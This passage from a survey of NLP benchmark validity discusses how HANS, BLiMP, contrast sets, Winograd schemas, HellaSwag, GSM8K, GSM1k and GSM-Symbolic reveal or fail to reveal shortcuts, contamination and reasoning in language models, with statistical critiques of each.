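Wang and colleagues noticed that some models treated the deletion of words as a sign of entailment, even where negation made this wrong. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" doesn't entail "I have never seen a hummingbird". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test built around errors of this kind. It targets three heuristics that often give the right answer on MNLI.

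| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that the heuristic wrongly accepts | MNLI examples for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: accept any hypothesis made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 and 261 |
| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 and 72 |
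| Constituent: accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 and 58 |

The counts in the last column show why a model might learn these rules. Even the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap rule may not prevent a model from learning it, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could learn that one exception and apply the rule to all other cases.

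McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 templates and generated 1,000 items from each. The heuristic gives the right answer for half the items and the wrong answer for the rest. They chose nouns that could plausibly be either subject or object, so that a model couldn't reject a sentence just because it was absurd, as it could with "The book read the student." They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction, so that a model would have had a chance to learn them.

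HANS is more informative than a test that is merely hard, because the heuristics predict a particular pattern of errors. A model that guessed would get about half of each kind of item right, while one that followed the heuristics would get nearly all of the entailment items right and nearly all of the others wrong. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI came close to the second pattern, mostly scoring below 10% on items where the heuristics fail. BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI, got 39% on items like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which doesn't entail "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

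People found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors differed from the models' errors. Online workers averaged 76%, with almost the same accuracy on both kinds of item, and three linguists averaged 97%.

*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) interprets a poor HANS score as a sign that a model is probably using the heuristics. This is reasonable, but the score doesn't show which heuristic the model is using. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so a model that only checked for shared words would fail all three kinds of item. One of McCoy and colleagues' models had no information about word order, so it must have treated all three kinds alike, and its failure on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" isn't specific evidence about how well it understands "if".

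A good score on HANS is also hard to interpret if the model has trained on similar items. McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates, and most then did very well. To check whether the models had only memorised the templates, the researchers left some kinds of example out of the training data. BERT did well on some of the omitted kinds but scored 0% on passive sentences with true hypotheses, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" paired with "The actor advised the lawyer". It had still seen many passives with false hypotheses, so it had probably learned to reject passives in general. But the extra training also helped BERT with comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", which weren't in HANS, so it had learned something beyond the templates.

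The subject–object swaps also show that judging a sentence's grammar is different from drawing inferences from it. Yoav Goldberg found in 2019 that the same version of BERT was good at predicting whether a verb should be singular or plural, which requires distinguishing the subject from the object. But it scored 0% on the swaps, where the correct inference depends on that distinction. McCoy and colleagues think BERT had the information but hadn't learned from MNLI how to apply it. The claim that BERT can tell subjects from objects is therefore well supported for predicting verb forms but poorly supported for inference.

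### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two items that differ in one controlled respect. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), uses such pairs to test models' grammatical knowledge without training them on a separate task. It has 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one acceptable and one not, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla".

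A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a sentence:

P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A sentence's probability alone is a poor guide to whether it is grammatical. "I like tea" is far more probable than the sentence about casseroles, though both are grammatical, because it is shorter and its words are more common. Comparing nearly identical sentences removes most of the effect of length and word frequency.

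Warstadt and colleagues generated the pairs with a program that fills templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words, each marked with its grammatical properties. The pairs cover 12 phenomena and are divided into 67 kinds, called paradigms, with 1,000 pairs in each paradigm. The table gives accuracy on six of the phenomena for a 5-gram model (which predicts each word from the previous four), GPT-2 (the best model they tested), and individual people.

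| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Agreement of words like "herself" | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Which objects a verb can take | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 71.9% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
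| Words like "ever" that usually need a negative or a question | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Limits on moving question words | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 53.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |

Across all 12 phenomena, the 5-gram model scored 61.2%, GPT-2 81.5% and people 88.6%. The majority vote of 20 people matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, so most of the contrasts are real.

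Some pairs may not isolate their phenomenon. "Disturbing" and "boasting" are different verbs, so a model might prefer one sentence because its verb is more common. Warstadt and colleagues point out that "boast" can take an object in another sense, as in "The spa boasts 10 pools", which further complicates the judgement.

Later words in a sentence can also affect the result. A model may wrongly assign "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The cats", yet still assign "The cats are numerous" a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" because "numerous" is much more probable after "are". Warstadt and colleagues compared their method with others that use only the critical word's probability and found similar results overall, with differences on some phenomena.

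Results also depend on the scoring rule. Liang and colleagues include BLiMP in HELM as a test of "linguistic knowledge", but they compare the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) rather than the probability of the whole sentence. The two methods can disagree whenever the sentences have different numbers of tokens. Suppose the acceptable sentence has a total log-probability of −30 over 10 tokens, and the unacceptable one has −32 over 11. The acceptable sentence has the higher total but the lower average, at −3.0 against about −2.9.

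The templates also produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues consider this harmless because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) disputes this. It cites evidence that implausibility may affect people's judgements even when they choose between two sentences, and asks how anyone could rule out a similar effect on models.

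Vázquez Martínez and colleagues mainly object that BLiMP's templates are too regular. In all six of its paradigms for subject–verb agreement, the verb agrees with the first noun in the sentence. A model that had learned only to match the verb to the first noun would therefore get "The sisters who met Cheryl bake" right, and BLiMP has no agreement items like "Behind the houses the dog barks", which such a model would get wrong.

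To find out how widespread such regularities are, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule for every paradigm, using only the presence or position of words. The rules averaged about 84% accuracy on BLiMP, slightly above GPT-2, and were perfect on 14 of the 67 paradigms. On Zorro, a similar benchmark with a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children, they averaged 94%. One Zorro paradigm is meant to test a restriction on forming questions, but always picking the sentence whose third-last word is "the" gives a perfect score.

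These results don't show that GPT-2 used such rules. The researchers wrote the rules after seeing the items and chose a different one where a paradigm called for it, whereas GPT-2 was not trained on BLiMP. But the 84%, like a high score from a partial-input baseline, shows that the items can be solved without the capability they are meant to test, so a high BLiMP score doesn't prove that a model has learned grammatical structure.

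The objection is stronger for small models. BabyBERTa is a neural model trained on about five million words of speech to children, and its designers presented its scores as evidence about how much grammar a child could learn from such speech. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on the same speech, one on the words and one on their parts of speech. At least one beat BabyBERTa on about a third of BLiMP's paradigms and nearly half of Zorro's.

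Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend adding sentences that linguists have written by hand. They use a collection that has eight versions of each sentence type, with the same structure but different words. If a judgement depends on structure, it should vary little across the eight. On average, people's ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations and the steadiest neural model's by 0.45, which suggests that word choice affected the models more than it affected people. But a model that used only three-word sequences varied by just 0.33 under one scoring method, so low variation alone doesn't show that a model knows grammar.

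Warstadt and colleagues cautioned against concluding too much from one kind of pair. The models mostly handled sentences in which "what" wrongly appears with an object still in place, such as "Brett knew what many waiters find the key". But the models failed on pairs like "Brett knew what many waiters find" and "Brett knew that many waiters find", where the second sentence is ungrammatical because it lacks an object. Either test alone would have been misleading about whether the models knew how "what" relates to the missing object.

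BLiMP also tests only a preference between sentences. A model may assign "No boy knew fewer than six guys" a higher probability than "No boy knew at most six guys" and still be unable to infer that every boy knew at least six. A good score on the quantifier pairs therefore supports a claim about a model's sensitivity to where quantifiers can appear, but not about its understanding of them.

### Contrast sets

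BLiMP's sentences come from templates, so they are easy to control but unlike most of what people write. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) start instead from items in an existing test set. They ask the dataset's authors to make small changes that usually alter the correct answer, and call an item's edited versions a contrast set. Most of the wording stays the same, so any annotation artifacts in it still point to the old answer.

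The task in one dataset is to identify which of two events happened first. In one item, Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the events, so a model that relied on the verbs alone would get the new version wrong.

Gardner and colleagues had experts edit items from ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. They recommend reporting consistency, the share of original items for which the model gets both the item and all its edited versions right.

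| Dataset | Original test items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| IMDb (whether a film review is favourable) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| English parsing (working out a sentence's structure) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

To check whether the edited items were worse or harder, Gardner and colleagues took the tests for four of the datasets, and none of them answered items they had written themselves. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals, a much smaller drop than the models had on most datasets. They were experts, though, and other people might have had a larger drop.

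Consistency is stricter than accuracy, but it depends on set size. Suppose a model gets each item right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will get 81% of two-item sets entirely right (0.9²), but only 53% of six-item sets (0.9⁶). BoolQ has nearly five edits per set and IMDb has one, so the table doesn't show that the BoolQ model was less consistent for any reason besides set size.

Some edits isolate a phenomenon well. In the parsing items, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" becomes "They demanded talks with great urgency". The "with" phrase describes the talks in the first sentence and the demanding in the second. The parser was fully right on only 17.3% of such sets, so it rarely changed its analysis when the meaning of the phrase changed. The same type of parser had scored over 95% on a standard parsing test.

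Other edits change too much. In one IMDb review, "extremely tolerant" becomes "extremely amused" and "quite sick" becomes "quite happy". A program that counted cheerful words would change its answer correctly without following the review. The reported differences between types of edit can also be within the margin of error. On the dataset about the order of events, the model got 66.5% of items right when the edit changed the order in which the text mentions the events, and 60.0% when it changed a word like "once". With roughly 200 and 100 items, that gap is about one standard error.

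Gardner and colleagues say that BoolQ, by contrast, has no clear set of "intended phenomena", because its questions are ordinary search queries. The drop from 86.1% to 71.1% shows that the model was less reliable than its test score suggested, but not that it lacked any particular capability. The editors could have started from Clark and colleagues' tags for kinds of inference.

Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model doesn't follow the correct rule near that item, but success on a few edits can't show that it does, because nobody can write every possible edit. Still, contrast sets take little effort for what they reveal, since most edits took one to three minutes, though the parsing edits took about fifteen.

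### Old failures and newer models

Samuel Bowman, who helped create SNLI, GLUE and BLiMP, argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that papers often cite the failures of old or weak models on tests like these as if those failures applied to current models.

In 2017, Jia and Liang added misleading text to SQuAD passages. The best model they tested scored 81 on ordinary passages and 39 on one set of altered ones. By 2019, a newer model scored 89 on the ordinary passages and 69 on the altered ones. Yet in 2020 Tal Linzen, a co-author of HANS, cited the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also looked at ten analyses of pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The choice of model can matter a great deal. On SuperGLUE's Winograd items, BERT did slightly worse than chance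 with a few examples, while the later DeBERTa scored 96%.

Bowman also objects to citing absolute scores on tests made up only of items a particular model got wrong. That model must score zero, however able it is, and similar models will also do badly. This objection doesn't apply to HANS or to contrast sets, because neither selected items based on whether a model failed them.

Bowman accepts that hype is a problem but thinks that understating what models can do is harmful too. If researchers tell a company that its useful system doesn't understand language, the company may stop trusting them and not believe them when they say the system is biased. Underestimates also leave people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

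Bowman's argument affects findings about models differently from findings about tests. BERT's failure on HANS is a finding about a model, and it becomes less relevant as better models appear. But a rule about the first noun solves BLiMP's agreement items, and that fact about the test is as true now as it was in 2023. Findings about tests become more important as models improve, because a shortcut may explain a high score.

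*UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts and tests it on a version of BERT from 2018. After ordinary training, the model got about 10% of HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap items right. BERT is a sensible choice for testing a repair because its fault is already known, but the 10% figure shouldn't be cited as a fact about the models of 2026.

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses newer models, from the LLaMA and Qwen families, and reports that a new training method improved their HANS scores, mainly on the items where the heuristics fail. The models therefore still had room to improve on those items. But they had trained on only a small part of MNLI, so the result may reflect that training more than what the models can do when simply asked.

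Word overlap may still explain success on newer tests. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that language models may do well on NLI items with metaphors because the premises and hypotheses share many words. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule that predicts the label from word overlap. The rule scored 57 out of 100 before the designers filtered the items, 54 on the normal version afterwards, and 40 on a harder version. Readers can therefore see how much of a model's score on each version word overlap could explain.

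*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) uses minimal pairs to study negative polarity items, words like "ever" and "anymore" that usually need a negative or a question. Güven and colleagues report that all 7,000 of BLiMP's pairs on this phenomenon use "ever", so those pairs cover only part of what they are meant to measure, a problem called construct underrepresentation. BLiMPPI has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages and draws on natural sentences instead of templates. One pair contrasts "Have you sent this to congress yet?" with the unacceptable "You have sent this to congress yet".

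All twelve multilingual models tested scored above 98% on the English pairs, where a 5-gram model scored 62.3%. The twelve were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they were far from the strongest available in 2026. Even if all its mistakes were on pairs that the 5-gram model got wrong, the lowest-scoring of the twelve still got about 95% of those pairs right, so the kind of short word sequences that the 5-gram model had learned can't explain its score. GPT-2's 78.9% on BLiMP's version of the phenomenon is out of date as a description of what language models can do, although the two sets of pairs are too different for an exact comparison.

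Across all 33 languages, the models averaged 94.5% on pairs that the 5-gram models got right and 87.7% on the rest. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest model and 2.8 for the best model, Gemma-3 27B. Whether the 5-gram models got a pair right predicted errors better than any other factor Güven and colleagues examined, and they recommend that every benchmark of this kind report a 5-gram score. Accuracy also varied greatly by language, with the twelve models averaging 98.5% on English but only 77.7% on Icelandic, so a claim that a model knows how these words work has to specify the language.

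But natural sentences are harder to control than templates. Güven and colleagues had people review samples of pairs in 17 languages, and in about 10% of judgements overall, and 30% for English, the reviewers said the pair lacked the intended contrast. This can happen when the changed sentence is still grammatical under another sense of a word. These rates probably overstate the problem, because the samples deliberately included pairs that models had got badly wrong. The researchers then corrected or removed the faulty pairs.

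## Items meant to require world knowledge, common sense or reasoning

A minimal pair can isolate one grammatical feature by keeping everything else the same. Common sense and reasoning are much harder to isolate, because a question that needs either also requires a model to read the question and know some facts. Researchers have tried to separate these abilities on the Winograd Schema Challenge, HellaSwag and GSM8K.

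### One score for several abilities

Suppose that every item in a benchmark requires a model to understand a text, know a fact and draw an inference. One model manages the reading on 95% of items, the knowledge on 90% and the reasoning on 80%. If the three are independent, so that trouble with one doesn't make trouble with another more likely, its expected accuracy is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

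Reporting this as "68% on reasoning" understates the model's reasoning by about 12 percentage points. The score can also rank models wrongly on reasoning. A second model that read equally well and reasoned correctly on 90% of items, but knew only 70% of the facts, would score about 60% and rank below the first model despite reasoning better. And if the first model's developers taught it every fact in the test, its score would rise to 76% with no change in its reasoning.

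Real abilities are probably not independent. If the first model's reading and knowledge failed only on items where its reasoning also failed, it would score 80%. If no two of these abilities failed on the same item, it would score 65%. The same three abilities could therefore produce any score from 65% to 80%.

Bean and colleagues suggest testing models on the knowledge that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, then adjusting the benchmark scores. In the example, the model would score 0.95 on a separate reading test and 0.90 on a knowledge test, and dividing 0.684 by 0.95 × 0.90 gives back 0.80. This adjustment works only if the abilities are independent and the model has no other way to reach the answer.

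### Winograd schemas

In "The delivery truck zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", readers take "it" to mean the truck. If we change "fast" to "slow", "it" means the bus. Grammar allows both readings, so a reader has to know that the faster vehicle overtakes the slower one. Hector Levesque and colleagues used sentences like this one in the Winograd Schema Challenge, which they proposed in 2011 as a direct test of common sense. They required that a system should not be able to find the answer from simple statistics about which words occur together.

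Language models later began to beat chance on the challenge's 273 items. A model can do the task by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and choosing the more probable sentence. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami et al., 2018) investigated whether the scores were evidence of common sense.

They first found that 13.5% of the items break the rule about word statistics. One such item is "I'm sure that my map will show this building; it is very famous." People describe buildings as famous more often than they do maps, so a model could choose "building" from that association alone. The largest version of GPT-2 available at the time scored 91.9% on these items, 65.7% on the others and 69.2% overall. Dropping the flawed items would lower its score by only 3.5 points, so they explain little of its lead over chance.

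The second test switched the two candidates in the 131 items where the sentence still made sense afterward. In one, Emma doesn't pass the ball to Janie "although she saw that she was open", and the first "she" refers to Emma. After the switch, it refers to Janie. A model that always picks the same name gets exactly one of the two versions right.

Trichelair and colleagues report how often each system's answer changed after the switch, which they call consistency. A changed answer means that the system got both versions right or both wrong. We can therefore calculate the share of items for which it got both right:

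both right = (original accuracy + switched accuracy + consistency − 1) / 2

| System | Original version | Switched version | Consistency | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 14 language models | 63.4% | 53.4% | 44.3% | 30.5% |
| GPT-2 (774 million parameters) | 67.9% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 46.6% |
| Knowledge Hunter | 58.8% | 58.8% | 90.1% | 53.8% |

Random guessing would get both versions of an item right 25% of the time. The group of 14 models did little better, despite scoring 63.4% on the original items. GPT-2 did much better, so at least some of its success depended on more than the names.

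Knowledge Hunter is a rule-based system that searches the web for evidence and ignores the names. So when the names are switched, its answers switch too, except when it finds no evidence and guesses. A program that ignored the names and picked a role at random, such as "the person passing the ball", would be perfectly consistent and get both versions right half the time. Knowledge Hunter's 53.8% is barely above that, so high consistency doesn't show common sense unless accuracy is high as well.

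Trichelair and colleagues concluded that problems with the tests explained most of the recent gains and that a small part was real progress. They also thought that items needing social or spatial awareness remained out of reach, but this can no longer be assumed of language models. As Bowman noted, DeBERTa later scored 96% on SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. A model that scored 96% on both the original items and those with the names switched would get both versions right at least 92% of the time, so it couldn't be relying on the names. It could still have memorised the sentences, which have been public for years.

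Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande, a much larger collection in the same style, and tried to enforce the rule about word statistics automatically. They trained simple classifiers to predict the answers and removed the items that the classifiers got right too reliably. This catches associations that a person reading the items would overlook, but only those that the classifiers can detect.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis et al., 2025) checked WinoGrande by deleting the sentence and leaving only the two options. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, about what guessing would give. This is only weak evidence that the filtering worked, because the options are single words, which can hardly reveal an answer on their own, and the deletion also removed any telltale associations within the sentence.

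### HellaSwag

In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short text. It followed a similar benchmark called SWAG. One SWAG item begins with someone lifting a piñata. The correct ending is "falls on the ground", and one of the wrong endings is "bounces bigger than a third". People wrote the correct endings for SWAG and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model could do well by recognising machine-written text. Trichelair and colleagues found that BERT scored 70.0% on SWAG when given only the endings, compared with 80.9% when given the whole item. Guessing would score 25%.

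HellaSwag was designed to make the wrong endings harder to recognise. Its opening texts and correct endings come from video descriptions and the how-to website WikiHow, and its wrong endings were generated with OpenAI's first GPT model. Adversarial filtering then kept the wrong endings that a model rated plausible but that people should find absurd. Human checkers reviewed the result. In 2019, people scored about 95% and the best models scored below 50%.

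The filter selected endings that fooled the models of the time, which didn't guarantee that the endings were good. Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for faults in all 10,042 items of the set researchers normally use for testing. On a sample of items, people agreed with Gemini about as often as they agreed with each other.

| Fault | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Language errors in the opening text | 30.9% |
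| Language errors in the correct ending | 24.1% |
| Language errors in at least one wrong ending | 68.6% |
| Wrong endings that are implausible in themselves | 85.1% |
| More than one correct ending | 8.0% |
| A reference answer that isn't the best ending | 1.1% |

One wrong ending recommends improving the colour of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". A reader can reject it without reading the text that precedes it. An earlier review of 300 items by Edwin Chen found errors in 36% of them, so the count depends heavily on what the reviewer treats as an error.

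These faults raise scores on some items and lower them on others. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 62% overall, but 54% on items with a language error in the correct ending and 65% on items with one in a wrong ending. It also scored 72% when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't, partly because the scoring rule tends to favour longer text.

Chizhov and colleagues also deleted the opening text, or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler. Without the opening, models gave the same answer as before on an average of about 68% of items. Contamination can't easily explain this, because a model that had memorised the reference answers wouldn't repeat wrong ones, and many of the unchanged answers were wrong. Pythia, for instance, gave the same wrong answer both times on 39% of items.

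The 68% shows that most items don't require a model to connect the ending to the opening text, which is what the task was meant to test. Models may still use the opening on many of those items. When Qwen 2.5 32B could see all the options, it scored 92% with the opening and 70% without it. Nearly all its unchanged answers were correct, and a model that read the opening carefully would also have got those items right.

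Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag is a weak measure of common sense, but concede that it "may still provide a useful engineering signal". Alongside other benchmarks, it may help developers compare two versions of a model, because for that they need only a score that tends to rise as models improve. To support a claim about common sense, they would also need evidence that the rise comes from common sense and not from, say, better detection of bad grammar.

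Removing the faulty items would eliminate most of the items about videos and leave mainly WikiHow tutorials. This would reduce construct-irrelevant variance, but the benchmark would then underrepresent the construct because the remaining items would cover a much smaller part of everyday life.

### GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, James writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. Cobbe and colleagues, who published GSM8K in 2021, called such problems "useful for probing the informal reasoning ability of large language models".

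Bean and colleagues used GSM8K as an example to demonstrate their checklist for benchmark designers, and GSM8K did well on several points. Cobbe and colleagues wrote new problems instead of reusing old ones, had people check them, and reported how much results varied between runs. They also said that the problems are difficult because they require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have liked labels showing how much each problem depends on each skill, since a single score mixes the two.

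Arithmetic is a third ability that affects scores. Cobbe and colleagues gave their model a calculator, but other teams may not, so the same model could get different scores in different laboratories. Bean and colleagues suggest that models could answer with an expression such as 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 and leave the calculation to the scoring program. They also point out that Cobbe and colleagues didn't analyse the models' errors or keep back any test items to check for contamination.

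They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but that its validity as a measure of logical reasoning is less clear. This seems right, because the items are a reasonable sample of school problems, but nobody has argued in detail that success on them should carry over to, for example, spotting a contradiction in a witness's statement.

### Fresh questions and contamination

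GSM8K's test questions and answers have been public since 2021, and developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. They often search that text for benchmark items to delete, but can miss reworded copies. Bean and colleagues add that if researchers keep whichever methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, the methods gradually become specialised for it, even if no model trains on the items.

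One way to detect either problem is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this with GSM1k. They had people write 2,108 problems without help from a language model, matching GSM8K's spread of solution lengths. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. After a further quality check, they removed more problems so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205 problems.

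Zhang and colleagues checked whether the GSM1k problems were harder than the GSM8K ones, since that could also explain a drop in scores. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models trained only on pre-2021 data, which predates GSM8K, each scored about the same on both tests. GSM1k was therefore about as hard as GSM8K, or slightly easier.

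Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower in almost every size and version, while the strongest models of 2024 scored about the same on both tests. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability also tended to drop more, as we'd expect if they had partly memorised it. But this relationship explained only about a third of the variation in rank (Spearman's r² = 0.36), so direct memorisation is probably not the only cause.

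The drops were also small compared with the scores. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, which it can't have seen. Contamination had inflated the GSM8K scores of such models, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that they can still reason. GSM1k can't show that this ability is reasoning in a broader sense, because it was made to resemble GSM8K and has the same limits.

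### Altered numbers and added clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and fills in each template 50 times. It also makes harder versions by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The first harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, and the second also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10.

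Problems in a further set, GSM-NoOp, include an added clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table gives accuracy for five of the 25 models tested.

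| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models imitate solution steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. They argue that changing the names in a problem should not affect a pupil who understands it.

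Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, object that much of the evidence could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought it notable that Gemma2-9B's accuracy varied by more than 12 points across the 50 versions of the test. But if a model has a 79% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score will have a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4.1 percentage points. Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0, less than this calculation predicts.

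The drops from the original problems to the altered ones are also uncertain, because there are only 100 originals. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the altered problems, and 1 did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a general decline across models.

They also noticed that the altered problems can have larger numbers. One original problem is about 62 toys, but its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini adds numbers of various sizes correctly, and estimated its chance of getting all three calculations in that problem right:

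0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 = 0.821

With numbers closer to the original, the result is 0.866. Errors in arithmetic could therefore lower its score on this template by 4.5 points, even if it understood every problem. Its actual drop across all the templates was 5.9 points. This calculation repeats the multiplication from the start of the section with real estimates, but one template can't show how much arithmetic matters in the other 99.

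Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they meant something different by reasoning. They think a true reasoner that can solve a problem should solve every renamed version of it, so its score shouldn't vary at all. They accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. Their standard makes sense when only the names change but is strict when the numbers change, since people who understand a problem still make arithmetic mistakes.

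Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that compares each original problem with its own variants, and found a significant change in eight. They then measured the size of the numbers in each problem by adding up their base-10 logarithms, so making a number ten times larger raises the total by one. The altered problems had larger numbers overall, and once the researchers allowed for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant.

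Długosz and colleagues also changed how the prompt presented the solved examples. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant in any of four other formats. For phi-2, it persisted when the examples were in ordinary language but disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the calculations, which suggests that arithmetic was its main difficulty. A drop that depends on the format, or on whether the model does the arithmetic itself, is poor evidence that a model can't reason.

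These reanalyses don't prove that the other models were unaffected, because with only 100 original problems, a real drop of five points could easily fail to reach significance. Neither reanalysis explains the larger effects in Mirzadeh and colleagues' table. Ivanova and colleagues point out that added clauses require more calculations, which creates more chances for error. But if each step has the same chance of error, each added step should lower accuracy by fewer points than the one before. Gemma2-9b-it instead lost 11 points with the first added clause and 26 with the second. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in its answers to the hardest problems and found 97.1% correct. The model must have had trouble working out what to calculate, although some clauses may also be harder than others.

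The irrelevant clauses had the largest effect, which Ivanova and colleagues agree was significant for every model, but the explanation is less certain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that many such clauses are ambiguous, because people don't usually mention small kiwis unless their size matters. The kiwi problem still has a clear answer, and so does a question about today's prices to which o1-preview mistakenly applied a price change from last year. But Mirzadeh and colleagues give no human scores for these problems, so we don't know how often people would make the same mistakes.

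Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't release GSM-NoOp, so for the retest Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, meant to be irrelevant, for 945 altered problems. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 took the new test in March 2026, and their scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the models scored at most two points lower with the clause than without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

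This is good evidence that irrelevant information alone doesn't make these models fail, including GPT-4o, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested. It is weaker evidence that ambiguity caused the original drop. The filter was a language model, and it may have rejected clauses because they cause language models to make mistakes. One rejected clause says that some bags held 8 kilograms each last season, and a careful reader might well ignore it. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first judge, and the drop was still close to zero. Human judges would make the result more convincing.

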